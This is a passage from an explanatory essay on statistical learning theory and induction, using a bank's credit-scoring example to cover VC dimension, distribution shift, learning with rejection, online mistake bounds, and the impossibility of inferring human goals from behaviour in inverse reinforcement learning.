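This can make a large difference. If 96 percent of new borrowers have the same attributes as someone in the records, a rule can be wrong about all the rest and still have an error of only 4 percent. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that in many realistic problems the two measures are nearly equal. If a feature varies continuously, the chance of drawing exactly the same case twice is zero, and so is the difference between the measures. For m yes-or-no attributes with all combinations equally likely, the expected difference is at most n/2^m after n examples.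 With 30 attributes and 10,000 records, this bound is about one in 100,000. Real combinations aren't equally likely, but the difference is often still tiny, and the learner can estimate it from the sample.

Counting only unseen cases isn't obviously closer to Hume's question either. Hume asks why anyone should expect the next loaf to nourish, even if it looks exactly like the last one. Similarly, if two borrowers with identical records can behave differently, the bank still has something to learn about a kind of borrower it has seen before.

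Wolpert also defended the uniform average against the objection that the real world favours some rules. He replied that as many weightings of the rules help one algorithm as help its rival, so the uniform weighting is the average case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this reply treats all weightings as equally likely, which is the same unsupported assumption applied to weightings instead of rules.

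Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, avoids weightings. His simplest result is about a learner who watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before it appears. The learner succeeds if every prediction is right from some point on. Any sequence on which a method succeeds must therefore be a finite opening followed by exactly the digits the method predicts, so there is only one such sequence for each opening. Because the finite openings can be put in a numbered list, each method succeeds on only countably many sequences. It fails on uncountably many, since no numbered list can contain every infinite sequence. Every method also has an "evil twin", a rival method that succeeds only on sequences where the original fails.

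Belot then relaxes the standard and allows mistakes as long as their share shrinks to zero. Each method now succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these are still rare in the sense that they form a meagre set. Suppose two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a sequence. A set is meagre if the second player can always keep the sequence out of it. Here the second player can do this by adding, on every turn, a run of digits that contradicts each of the method's predictions and is as long as the whole sequence so far. After each of these turns, at least half of the predictions have been wrong, so the share of mistakes never shrinks to zero.

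The objection to Wolpert's average doesn't apply to these results, since they don't assign a probability to any situation. For the same reason, they give no grounds to expect failure. The sequences in which half the digits are 1s in the long run also form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. Belot's theorems don't conflict with the PAC guarantee either. The guarantee requires a restricted class and a fixed source of cases, and the learner in Belot's theorems has neither, because a sequence can continue in any way.

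### Telling whether the conditions hold

Harman and Kulkarni's answer is useful only if someone can tell whether a class has finite VC dimension. Zhao proves that no general procedure can do this. Each class is described by a formula with an adjustable setting, and each value of the setting gives one rule. For any computer program, Zhao constructs a formula about whole numbers whose rules label cases by looking up entries in the list of inputs on which the program stops. To label n points in every possible way, the formula needs 2ⁿ entries. The VC dimension is therefore infinite exactly when the program stops on infinitely many inputs, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. Even a procedure that may change its answer any finite number of times before settling would be wrong about some programs.

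Zhao concludes that the VC theorem only moves the problem of induction, from asking when the method is reliable to asking when the condition for its reliability holds.

The result is less damaging than it sounds. Zhao grants that people can usually tell whether a particular class has finite VC dimension, and that they can estimate the dimension from data when they can't calculate it exactly. Also, any class defined by a single formula about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and exponentiation has finite VC dimension, which includes polynomials of any fixed degree. This no longer holds if the formula can also use the sine function, because the curves sin(αx) have infinite VC dimension even though α is their only adjustable number. A general test would matter to someone who wanted one justification for all inductions, but on Sober's view nobody needs one, so the bank has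 to check only the class it uses.

Shai Ben-David, Pavel Hrubeš and three co-authors found a different kind of limit in *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019). In their problem, the learner sees unlabelled points drawn from an unknown distribution over finitely many points, and has to name a finite set that contains most of the probability. If the points are whole numbers, the learner can name every number up to the largest it has seen. After m examples, the next draw exceeds that number with probability at most 1/(m + 1). This method fails if the points are real numbers between 0 and 1, because there are infinitely many below any positive one. Whether some other method works depends on the continuum hypothesis, a claim about how many real numbers there are. The standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that hypothesis, and they can't settle whether this problem is learnable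 either.

The result implies that no quantity like the VC dimension can characterise learnability in every kind of problem. It has little bearing on the bank. The learner in the proof is an arbitrary mathematical function, which need not be computable, and the difficulty arises only when there are more possible cases than even an infinite numbered list could hold. A class of rules for predicting yes-or-no labels is still PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A bank that records a limited number of digits has only finitely many possible borrowers, so any class it uses has finite VC dimension, although with 30 attributes and no restriction on the rules that dimension is about a billion.

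## Getting a guarantee when future cases differ from past ones

PAC learning's fourth concession is to assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, which often isn't true in practice. A recession, for example, changes who applies for loans. Theorists have replaced this assumption with weaker ones. These don't solve Hume's problem, because they still require some link between past and future, but they allow guarantees in many situations that the original guarantee doesn't cover.

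A rule that fits past cases can fail completely when the distribution shifts. Suppose a bank makes loans in multiples of $100, from $100 to $100,000. All its past loans were odd multiples of $100, and every borrower repaid. All its future loans will be even multiples, and every borrower will default. The bank considers rules of the form "predict default if the loan is at least t", including one whose threshold is so high that it predicts repayment for everyone. That rule is right about every past borrower, so no sample of past loans, however large, counts against it, but it is wrong about every future borrower. The example is adapted from one in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010).

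### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for every rule in the class:

error on new cases ≤ error on past cases + D + λ.

D is a distance between the two distributions. Two rules in the class may disagree on a different share of past cases than of new ones, and D is the largest such difference for any pair of rules. Two threshold rules disagree only about loans between their thresholds. The numbers of odd and even sizes in any such range differ by at most one out of 500, so D is 0.002 in the example.

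λ shows whether one rule could serve both periods. For each rule, add its error on past cases to its error on new ones. The smallest total in the class is λ. In the example it is 0.998, because lowering the threshold to get more even loans right gets almost as many odd loans wrong. The bound therefore allows an error of 0 + 0.002 + 0.998 = 1, which is the error that occurs. In a milder case, with 3 percent error on past cases, D of 4 percent and λ of 2 percent, the bound is 9 percent.

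The proof compares the learned rule h with h*, the rule that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a new case, either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. So the error of h on new cases is at most the error of h* on new cases plus the rate at which the two rules disagree there. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement on past cases, which is at most the sum of their past errors, because they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of h on new cases is therefore at most its past error plus D plus λ, the sum of the errors of h* on past and new cases.

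The bank can estimate the first term from its records. It can estimate D without knowing who will default, by searching loan applications for the pair of rules whose disagreements best separate past applicants from new ones. For threshold rules, about 199,000 applications from each period reduce the theorem's allowance for sampling error to 5 percentage points, with 99 percent confidence. The total variation distance is a simpler measure, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of cases, but no method can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

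λ is harder, because it depends on labels the bank doesn't have. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that a learner generally can't estimate it without labels for new cases. He does make the bound tighter. Suppose there is no shift and the best rule errs on 10 percent of borrowers. Then D is 0 and λ is 20 percent, so the older bound gives 30 percent for that rule.

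Stavropoulos instead looks for a rule h that, for every rule f in the class, disagrees with f on new cases at most ε more often than f is wrong on past cases. The bank can check this condition without new labels. Applying it to h* shows that the error of h on new cases is at most λ + ε, or about 20 percent in this example. If there is a shift, the bound also includes a distance similar to D.

### Assumptions that are not enough

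Many methods assume covariate shift, which means that the mix of cases changes but any given case would get the same label in either period. This assumption is weaker than it sounds. The odd and even loans satisfy it because no loan size occurs in both periods. In their impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues proved that adding either a small D or a small λ to covariate shift is not enough to guarantee learning. Under either pair of assumptions, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a target for which the learner has an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

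A small D is not enough for a guarantee. Everyone with an even loan might default in one possible world and repay in another. In both worlds, the bank has the same data, which include outcomes for the odd loans but not for the even ones. Whatever rule it learns from these data, the rule's error rates on even loans in the two worlds add up to 1.

A small λ isn't enough for a guarantee either, for a similar reason. Suppose all new borrowers want loans larger than 99 percent of past ones. Whether they all default or all repay, some threshold rule predicts all of them correctly and loses little accuracy on past loans, because few of those were that large. So λ is small either way, but the bank can't tell which rule to use.

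A small D and a small λ are enough together, by the bound above, and covariate shift adds nothing to them.

One popular remedy is to give more weight to training cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose past borrowers repaid the largest 1 percent of loans, defaulted on the next largest 2 percent, and repaid the rest. Suppose also that all new borrowers want loans in the largest 1 percent. Ordinary training sets the threshold at the bottom of the 2 percent band, where it is wrong only about the largest 1 percent of past loans, so it predicts that every new borrower will default. Reweighted training counts only those largest loans and predicts that every new borrower will repay. If the new borrowers do repay, reweighting cuts the error from 100 percent to zero. If they default, it raises the error from zero to 100 percent. D is the same in both situations, λ is 2 percent in the first and 1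 percent in the second, and the bank can't tell from its data which situation it is in.

Another remedy is to train a neural network to find features that have the same distribution in both periods. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the distributions match and training error is low, but the network still fails on new cases. In the example of odd and even loans, rounding each odd size up to the next even one makes the distributions identical. This reduces D to zero but leaves λ at 1, and "everyone repays" still fits the past perfectly and fails on every new borrower.

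Stronger assumptions help, but the learner may still need a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows, even when the target belongs to a small class and the assumptions about how the distributions are related are very strong. In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled, and the number of labelled ones depends on the VC dimension as usual.

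### Declining to answer

The learner can also decline to classify some cases, which the bank could pass to a loan officer. In PQ learning, defined in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), the learner gets n labelled cases from the past distribution P and n unlabelled cases from the new distribution Q, which can be any distribution. The target must stay the same and lie in the class, so λ is zero. The learner returns a rule and a set of cases on which to use it.

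Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a rule h that fits all the records. It then searches the class for a rival that also fits the records but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new cases. If it finds one, it declines every case on which the two disagree and searches again. It stops when no such rival is left, after at most 1/ε rounds. The cases that Rejectron still accepts and h gets wrong then make up at most a fraction ε of the new sample, since otherwise the target itself would be a rival. Rejectron never declines a case that appears in the records, so it seldom declines further cases from the past distribution.

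With VC dimension d, the theorem uses the quantity

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner accepts and misjudges at most a fraction 2ε* of new cases, and it declines at most a fraction ε* of cases from the past distribution. For rectangles and δ = 0.01, about 165,000 labelled records and as many new applications are enough to limit these fractions to 10 percent and 5 percent. Without shift, the general formula gave 5,135 examples for 5 percent error. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because for some classes every PQ learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples rather than d/ε.

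The theorem doesn't cap the share of new borrowers that the bank declines. It can exceed the share declined under the past distribution by as much as the total variation distance. If unfamiliar kinds of borrower replace 30 percent of the familiar ones, the bank may decline up to 35 percent of applicants, and if all applicants are of unfamiliar kinds, it may decline them all. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that refusals can fall unfairly on groups missing from the training data. For software that classifies faces, they think it is better to collect more varied data, or sometimes not to use machine learning.

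The learner has to see the new cases before it decides which to decline. Otherwise someone could find one case that the rule gets wrong and submit it repeatedly. Unfamiliar cases may also be noticeable only as a group. For instance, a program trained on lung scans from before 2019 might judge each COVID-19 scan normal, although a large cluster of them would be suspicious. A version of the guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows h picks the whole set of new cases. *Learning When to Stop (2026)* extends PQ learning from single decisions to sequences of actions, for systems that learn by imitation.

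None of this helps if the target lies outside the class. With the odd and even loans, Rejectron would start with the rule "everyone repays". Once the records include loans near the top of the range, the other rules in the class that fit the records differ from this one on only a few of the largest loans. Rejectron would then stop, make a prediction for every new borrower and be wrong each time. Even a slightly imperfect class weakens the guarantee. If the best shared rule errs on at most a fraction η of cases in each period, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below a constant times √η. Ignoring the constant, an η of 1 percent gives a lower bound of 10 percent.

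### Testing before trusting a rule

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner reject the whole batch of new cases. Two conditions must each hold with probability at least 1 − δ: if the learner accepts the batch, its rule has error at most ε on the new cases, and if the new cases have the same distribution as the training cases, the learner accepts. The learner may therefore reject a batch whose distribution has shifted, even if its rule would have had low error on that batch.

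Known methods for computing distances such as D take exponential time even for halfspaces, which compare a weighted total of features with a threshold, as the credit-scoring rules do. To save time, Klivans and colleagues compare averages instead: the average of each feature, of each product of two features, and so on up to products of k features. The learner rejects if any average for the new cases is too far from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled data and predicts "yes" where the polynomial is positive. This works for classes whose rules lie between two such polynomials that are close together on the training distribution. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so matching averages ensure that the two polynomials stay close on the new cases.

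With N features, the method takes roughly N^k time. For halfspaces, it assumes that the training features follow a normal distribution, and k grows like 1/ε². If some halfspace is right about every case in both periods, a more elaborate method reduces the exponent to about log(1/ε). If no halfspace is, the guaranteed error is a constant times λ, plus ε, and no method of this kind can avoid depending on λ. Some classes are much harder to test than to learn. For convex sets with normally distributed features, known PAC learners take time exponential in roughly √N for a fixed ε, while any learner that meets the two conditions takes time exponential in N.

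Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, if nothing is assumed about the distributions, an efficient method for rejecting whole batches gives an efficient method for declining individual cases, and vice versa. This holds even though rejecting a whole batch seems much cruder.

The harder direction begins with a tester that accepts batches of m past cases but tends to reject batches of m new ones. If the past cases in a batch are replaced with new ones one at a time, some single replacement must lower the probability of acceptance by at least 1/m of the total drop, so the tester can be used to tell a past case from a new one slightly better than chance. The learner combines many such weak signals to sort cases into regions. It uses its rule in regions where the tester accepts, and declines cases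 in regions that contain almost only new ones. The remaining regions contain so few new cases that mistakes there hardly matter.

The equivalence also carries over a known obstacle. Without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient tester for halfspaces would give an efficient PAC learner for general DNF formulas, and finding such a learner is a long-standing open problem. A routine like Valiant's ORACLE, which labels cases the learner chooses, gets around this obstacle. Klivans and colleagues use such queries, made before the learner sees the new cases, to give an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces that works for any distributions. The answers locate the boundary precisely enough for the learner to be sure of the labels of cases far from it. The learner then transforms the remaining cases to move many of them away from the boundary, and repeats the procedure.

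Some limits on speed remain even if we assume normally distributed training features. Stavropoulos proved that, for testers that meet his stricter condition on h, the exponent for halfspaces must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. The result covers algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, a class that includes gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks.

### Counting mistakes instead of assuming a distribution

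Online learning assumes no probability distribution over cases. Cases arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. The learner predicts each label and then sees the true one. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes, however long the sequence.

Suppose the target is on the bank's list of 2²⁰ rules. The bank can predict each label by majority vote among the rules that fit all the past labels. Every mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so the bank makes at most 20 mistakes, and this bound involves neither ε nor δ. If no rule on the list is perfect, the bank can pick a rule at random in each round, favouring those with better records. Over T rounds, it makes on average at most √(T ln|H| / 2) more mistakes than the best rule, which is about 263 more in 10,000 rounds. These bounds hold even if the bank's own decisions affect who applies next.

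Infinite classes can be much harder to learn online than in the PAC setting. The rules "default if the ratio of debt to income is at least t", where t can be any real number, have VC dimension 1, and the general formula gives 1,284 examples at the usual ε and δ. Online, an adversary can force a mistake in every round, because it can always choose a ratio between two of the remaining thresholds, as in the earlier game about learning rates. It presents a ratio of 1/2, waits for the prediction and announces the opposite label. It then presents 1/4 if that label was "default" and 3/4 if it was "repay", and keeps halving the remaining interval. After every round, some threshold still fits all the labels.

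The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make. It is defined using trees with k levels, in which each branching point is a case and the two branches from it are the case's two possible labels. The next case may be different on each branch. The class shatters a tree if, for each of the 2^k paths from top to bottom, some rule in the class gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the largest k for which the class shatters some tree with k levels, or infinity if there is no largest k.

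An adversary can force k mistakes by walking down a shattered tree of depth k and always taking the branch that the learner didn't predict. Littlestone proved that the best learner never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension. Any shattered set of k cases gives a shattered tree of depth k, with the same case at every node on a level, so the VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension. Threshold rules on a continuous scale shatter trees of every depth. If the bank rounds the ratios so that only 2²⁰ different threshold rules remain, the Littlestone dimension is 20.

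Letting the learner decline cases doesn't solve the problem by itself. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even intervals on a line can't be learned in online models that allow this. Their own model appears easier because the learner sees many new cases before it has to commit.

### Concepts that must hold up in new environments

In *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, Jessica Taylor asks which of these tools could teach an AI system a concept that stays correct in new environments. She starts from an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that concepts learned by induction may fail there, partly because human values are complex and fragile and partly because the training data may not cover the cases that matter. The ordinary PAC guarantee doesn't address this worry. Online learning limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen, so one of the bank's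 20 mistakes could fall on a decision that matters more than all the others.

Taylor sees more potential in active learning, in which the learner looks for a case that splits the remaining rules evenly and asks a person to label it. If it can always find such a case, it can identify the right rule among 2²⁰ with 20 questions and no mistakes. But such a case may not exist. Suppose the class contains one base rule and a million variants, each of which differs from the base rule on a different single case. If the base rule is right, each question eliminates at most one variant. Taylor points out that a class of computer programs could have this problem. The learner might prefer the base rule because it has a short description, but she doesn't know whether that would work.

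The same class is easy to learn by the other standards. Its Littlestone dimension is 1, since a learner that follows the base rule can identify the right variant from its first mistake. A PAC learner can ignore any variant whose special case is rare. But neither guarantee rules out that one mistake, which could be on the pivotal decision.

The learner could rule this out by declining every case on which any two remaining rules disagree. It would then never be wrong, provided the class contains the target. In 1988, Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan studied this requirement together with a second one, that the learner decline few cases. Goldwasser and colleagues report that Jyrki Kivinen showed two years later that meeting both requirements takes an exponential number of examples even for learning rectangles, with uniformly distributed cases and no shift.

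All these methods treat a concept as a function from data to labels, so Taylor also asks what kind of data a moral concept should apply to. People can judge written descriptions of decisions, so a system could learn from those. To act on what it had learned, it would have to translate its own model of the world into similar descriptions, and people might be unable to understand that model. More labelled descriptions would not solve this problem, which she describes as one of ontology identification, or matching the categories in a system's model to the ones people use.

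## Stating exactly what behaviour cannot reveal about goals

In every problem so far, the examples could carry labels that came from the target itself, such as the bank's records of who had defaulted. Someone who wants to learn a person's goals usually has no such labels and has to infer the goals from what the person does. More evidence can resolve some of the uncertainty this leaves, but never all of it.

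### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a numerical score to situations and actions, and the program looks for a good policy, a rule for how to act in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for a reward function that explains it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

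Too many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. If the reward is zero in every situation, all policies collect the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues credit Ng and Russell with this point in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Early algorithms avoided the zero answer by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That reward function is more useful, but the behaviour is no evidence for it over the others that fit.

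We can also rule out the zero answer by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but not always. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a constant reward can't explain arbitrary behaviour under such a model, because a person with no preferences would choose every action equally often. The standard version makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. If someone chooses tea 73 percent of the time and coffee 27 percent, tea is worth ln(73/27), or about one unit, more than coffee, but the choices don't reveal whether the values are 1 and 0 or 10 and 9.

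More ambiguity remains when actions have later consequences. Suppose a person values a reward tomorrow at 0.9 times the same reward today. Suppose also that we change any reward function by adding a bonus of 10 for each day at a café and subtracting 9 from any action that leads to the café the next day. On the day of the action, tomorrow's bonus is worth 9, so the two changes cancel and the person behaves as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that behaviour in one environment identifies the reward function only up to changes of this kind, however rich the data. The ambiguity matters if the environment changes. If the road to the café closes, the altered function still subtracts 9 for setting out, although no bonus follows.

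Economists who study choices over time face the same problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they often assume that the discount factor (the 0.9 above) is known and that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. Some predictions about how people would behave in changed circumstances hold even when these assumptions leave the reward function partly undetermined.

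### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward function

These results depend mostly on the assumption that people are rational, or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without it. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, ignorance and biases. A behavioural model is an assumption about the planner.

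They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so that a shortage of data is not an issue. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if together they produce it.

Suppose someone can smoke or abstain each evening, and always smokes. The table shows three pairs compatible with this behaviour, and what a helper would do if it accepted each one and maximised the reward.

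| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Choice | Helper's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Smokes | Brings cigarettes |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Smokes | Takes them away |
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Smokes | Either |

The reward function in the second row could belong to an ordinary smoker who wants to stop but gives in to the craving every evening, so the idea of an anti-rational person is less absurd than it sounds.

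Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because one such planner outputs that policy for every reward function.

In the example, a planner assigns one of two actions to each of the three reward functions, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 24 pairs of planner and reward function. For each reward function, four of the eight planners lead to smoking. So, as with the breakfasts, if all 24 pairs are considered equally likely at the start, seeing the person smoke leaves the probability of each reward function at one third.

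Armstrong and Mindermann also connect the result to another of Hume's arguments, that no description of what is can establish what ought to be without a further premise. Here the description is the policy, and the missing premise is about the planner.

### Why simpler explanations don't win

The usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem is to favour simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann claim that this doesn't help when inferring goals from behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function.

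Suppose that a short instruction in the chosen programming language takes 100 bits. Adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" to any compatible pair yields the policy, so no compatible pair can be more than 100 bits shorter than the policy. Each of the following false pairs can be made from the policy with one short instruction. The first combines a zero reward with a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward. The second combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy would do and 0 for anything else. The third reverses the signs in the second, so its planner takes the lowest immediate reward and its reward function gives -1 for whatever the policy would do. All three are therefore within 200 bits of the shortest compatible pair, however long the policy is. In the smoking example, they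 are the three rows of the table.

If a person's true reward function is R and their true planner is p, the same policy also results from pairing −R with a planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Specifying this reversal takes only a few bits, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture the remaining claim, that the true pair is considerably longer than the false ones, and give arguments for it. A realistic planner has to include the strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the prices a person would pay, but not how much of each price is due to bias and how much to taste. People also disagree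 about which choices are biased, across cultures and within them, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Settling each of these questions adds information that the policy doesn't contain. If the true pair is even 20 bits longer than a false one, a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit makes the true pair about a million times less probable.

This depends on the programming language, as simplicity did in the "grue" riddle. In some language the true pair has a one-bit name, but designing that language would require already knowing the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which the basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They also show that simplicity still fails to identify the true pair even if running time is counted as well as program length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally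 complex excludes the three false pairs, but probably not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

The sign reversal is more troubling than the conjecture, because it doesn't depend on how complex the true pair is. Even if a realistic account of the smoker were very short, its opposite would be about as short.

### What a wrong pair would cost

Regret is the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. The false pairs lead to different kinds of regret. A helper that accepts the zero reward has no reason to prefer one outcome over another, so it might do anything. A helper that accepts a reward for doing whatever the person's policy does would copy the person's behaviour, including mistakes, and its regret would be the reward lost through those mistakes. A helper that accepts −R would aim for what the person most wants to avoid.

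Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. The smoker may value getting cigarettes at 1 and losing them at −1, or the reverse, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the helper brings cigarettes with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) in the first case and 2q in the second. These add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. Behaviour alone can't rule out a regret this large, but the result doesn't show that a typical inferred goal would lead to one.

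### Why no sample size is enough

In PAC learning, each new example makes a bad rule less likely to fit all the data. But a false pair that produces the right policy always predicts behaviour correctly. It fits any number of examples with probability 1, so no choice of ε or δ helps by itself.

PAC learning still works for the policy, using a person's decisions instead of the bank's records, and more observations can fix a shortage of data. But even perfect knowledge of the policy leaves every reward function possible. "Green" and "grue" make different predictions about emeralds after 2029, whereas two pairs of planner and reward function with the same policy predict the same choices in every situation the person could face.

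Of the four concessions in PAC learning, only the restricted class could remove this ambiguity, and the restriction has to cover the planner. Behaviour is a poor test of such a restriction. The bank can discover from its records that its class is bad. But the second half of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that any planner that can produce the observed policy does so for some reward function, so a wrong behavioural model can fit the data perfectly.

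### Watching a rational person in chosen environments

One reply is to keep assuming that the person is rational but vary the circumstances. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proposed letting the learner select the environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) develops the idea for a person who brings the same underlying concerns to many tasks, such as a driver who cares about courtesy whether parking or changing lanes. Each task adds its own known reward, and the person maximises the total.

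The learner builds an artificial environment in which the person can either stay in a situation forever or move to a reference situation worth zero. Staying implies that the unknown reward plus the task's reward is at least zero, and leaving implies that the total is at most zero. The learner then adjusts the task's reward and offers the choice again, much as one could find out what a job is worth to a worker by varying the pay.

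The unknown reward lies between −1 and 1, and each task halves the range of possible values. After five tasks the midpoint of the range is within about 0.03 of the true reward, and after ten it is within 0.001. The number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of situations, because the person shows their choice in every situation during each task. The method finds the reward function up to a constant, which has no effect on behaviour in any task.

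If the learner can't choose the tasks, this guarantee disappears. The same task might come up forever, leaving the original ambiguity in place, but the learner could then copy the person. Amin and colleagues instead bound the number of tasks in which the learner does noticeably worse than the person would. The learner keeps a region of possible reward functions and acts on the one at its centre. After each mistake, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, and the learner discards the part of the region that the demonstration contradicts. With ten unknown numbers, each mistake shrinks the region's volume by at least 4 percent. The number of mistakes grows at most like d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknowns and ε is the loss the person will tolerate.

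These results show that some unidentifiable targets become identifiable with a different kind of data. But they don't resolve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because they depend on the assumption that the person is rational and wants the task's reward. An anti-rational person who had the opposite concerns and disliked the task's reward as much as the rational person liked it would make all the same choices.

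### Learning the biases from data

Another option is to learn the planner as well. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this with simulated agents on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had positive or negative rewards. Some agents planned perfectly. Others gave in to small rewards nearby, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square. A neural network modelled the unknown planner.

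Assuming that an agent uses the same planner in every task isn't enough, since an anti-rational planner can also be the same in every task. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two further assumptions. In the first, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. In the second, they assumed that agents are close to optimal, and trained the network to imitate an optimal planner before adjusting it to the real agents. The table shows the share of the maximum reward obtained by acting on the inferred reward function, averaged over twelve kinds of agent.

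| Treatment of the planner | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. That learner was the best at predicting behaviour, but it learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72.4 percent of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 62 to 64 percent for the learners with an extra assumption.

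The network was also an inexact planner. For optimal agents, exact planning with the correct behavioural model achieved 98.1 percent, compared with about 87 percent for the learned planners. The same method achieved only 8.7 percent when the agents chose noisily. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners need a middle ground between flexible data-driven methods and knowledge of human biases. They did not test real people, whose biases may also differ between tasks.

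*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the impossibility result and learns the behavioural model from cases with known rewards. This makes goal inference much more like the bank's problem, with behaviour as the case and the reward function as the label, so more examples do help. But someone has to know what the people in the training cases want, and those people have to resemble the ones the system meets later.

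A bias can even help an observer who knows about it to infer a person's goals. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person turns away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer cannot tell from that choice which one it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. It first assumes only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks to zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by treating the latest choice as the best one. But no method can guarantee that its average error about the size of the rewards will shrink, because someone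 who settles on thrillers early may like comedies nearly as much or not at all.

If the person is noisily rational and gradually learns the true rewards, an observer can infer the differences between those rewards from how often the person makes each choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case, with the degree of noise as part of the model. So what an observer can learn from the same choices depends on the behavioural model.

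### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no observation of behaviour can establish, such as "people are close to rational in simple tasks". People constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions. Leike and colleagues rely on the same ability when they assume that a system can learn a user's intentions from enough feedback, on the grounds that most humans can learn each other's. The theorem doesn't refute their assumption, but the feedback has to supply the normative assumptions that behaviour cannot establish.

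People can also say what they want, and Leike and colleagues point out that telling an assistant "I would like coffee at 8 every morning" is much easier than making coffee at 8 for several days. But speaking is also behaviour, and a planner that makes people say the opposite of what they want can explain any statement. Statements help if we assume that people usually mean what they say, which is more plausible than assuming they always act rationally, though people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

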